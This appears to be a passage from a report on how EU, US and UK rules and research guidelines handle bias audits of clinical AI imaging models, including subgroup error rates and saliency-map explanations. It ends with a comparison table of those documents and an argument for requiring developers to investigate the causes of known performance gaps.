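Auditors need to know which group each patient belongs to in order to compare error rates between groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin and health. The original AI Act allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a, already in force, extends this permission to organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

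Sex is not a special category of personal data, but a radiograph and a diagnosis are health data, so an audit by sex involves restricted data too. Processing must be strictly necessary, and the auditor must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The data may not be passed to other parties and must be deleted once the bias is corrected or their retention period ends.

The last two conditions could hinder the audits described so far. A hospital that used this permission could not simply send its images to an outside group that can run slice discovery or generate counterfactual images. A developer who deleted the data straight after a repair could not check whether the same patients' maps had changed too. Other legal grounds, such as those for research, may allow more. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige hospitals to look for bias, so a hospital that never compares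 women and men does not breach it.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

American regulators rely more on recommendations. Matsuzaka and Iyoda list transparency and human oversight as recommended rather than mandatory in the US, and find no explicit mandate on bias. By July 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

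In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommended that developers test performance in relevant subgroups, including by sex, and tell users about known limitations and gaps in the data. It did not require saliency maps or other post-hoc explanations for approval. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in final form, but developers have good reason to follow it because the FDA reviews their applications.

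Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under it that covers "patient care decision support tools", including clinical AI. As issued, the rule prohibited discrimination through these tools. It also gave hospitals, from May 2025, an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors" measuring race, sex, age or some other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

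That wording suits a risk calculator that takes the patient's sex as an input. It is less clear what it means for a network whose only input is a radiograph. The network's features will almost certainly encode sex, and its false alarms may be more common in women, but a hospital that checked only the list of inputs would miss this. The general prohibition would still apply, but the hospital would need error rates by sex to detect the problem. The rule did not explicitly require those rates, and it did not require explanations either.

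The MHRA (the UK's medicines regulator), the FDA and Health Canada have jointly issued two sets of principles relevant to an audit. The 2021 set recommends giving users information on a model's performance in appropriate subgroups. The 2024 set, on transparency, lists the model's logic as information to communicate "when available". Neither set is binding, and neither suggests checking whether the logic differs between subgroups.

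### Research guidelines

Journals and research groups have their own standards, which can apply to a model years before a regulator reviews it. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for articles on clinical prediction models. Researchers following it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe anything they did to make the model fairer. Without the intervals, a gap between subgroups as uncertain as the pneumonia network's can look well established.

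STANDING Together (2024) makes 29 recommendations on health data. Under these, those who compile a dataset should document who is in it and who is missing, and those who use it should name the groups at risk of harm in advance and report how the model performs for them. Naming the groups beforehand makes it harder to search through dozens of comparisons and report the most striking one. Specifying the regions, methods and scores in advance would help with saliency maps for the same reason, since an auditor has many to choose from.

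FUTURE-AI (2025), a consensus of 117 experts from 50 countries, comes closest to connecting explanations with fairness audits. Fairness and explainability are two of its six principles. It recommends that developers collect data on patients' attributes and evaluate the model for bias. It also recommends that they determine with users whether explanations are needed and, if so, evaluate those explanations. But these recommendations are under separate headings, and a developer could follow both by testing fairness with error rates and having a panel of doctors evaluate the explanations without knowing the patients' sex.

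| Document | Status | Results by subgroup | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding for new medical devices from August 2028 | Required in technical documentation, and in instructions where appropriate | Information that helps explain the output, where applicable |
| FDA draft guidance (2025) | Not binding | Recommended | Not required |
| Section 1557 rule (2024) | Binding as issued | Not explicitly required | Not required |
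| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles (2021, 2024) | Not binding | Recommended | The model's logic, when available |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting guideline | Yes, for key subgroups | Not required |
| STANDING Together (2024) | Voluntary | Recommended | Not required |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended if users need them |

None of these documents calls for comparing explanations by subgroup. The evidence on saliency maps makes that omission defensible. A bare requirement to "compare explanations between women and men" would be easy to satisfy, and the results would be hard to interpret, because the developer could choose the saliency method, the training run and the region to report. A useful rule would have to require at least a chance level for each image and controls like those in Jaheen's audit of mammogram maps. Even then, there would be no agreed limit for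 the resulting number. Regulators can debate how large a gap in false-positive rates is acceptable because each extra false alarm burdens a patient, but nobody knows how large a difference in saliency over the breast shadow would harm anyone.

Requiring developers to investigate the cause of a known gap would be more useful. If a classifier produced more false alarms in women, the developer would have to name the suspected causes, test them by changing the image, the threshold or the mix of patients, and report the effect on the gap. Saliency maps could help the developer identify suspected causes, but the rule would not need to mention maps.
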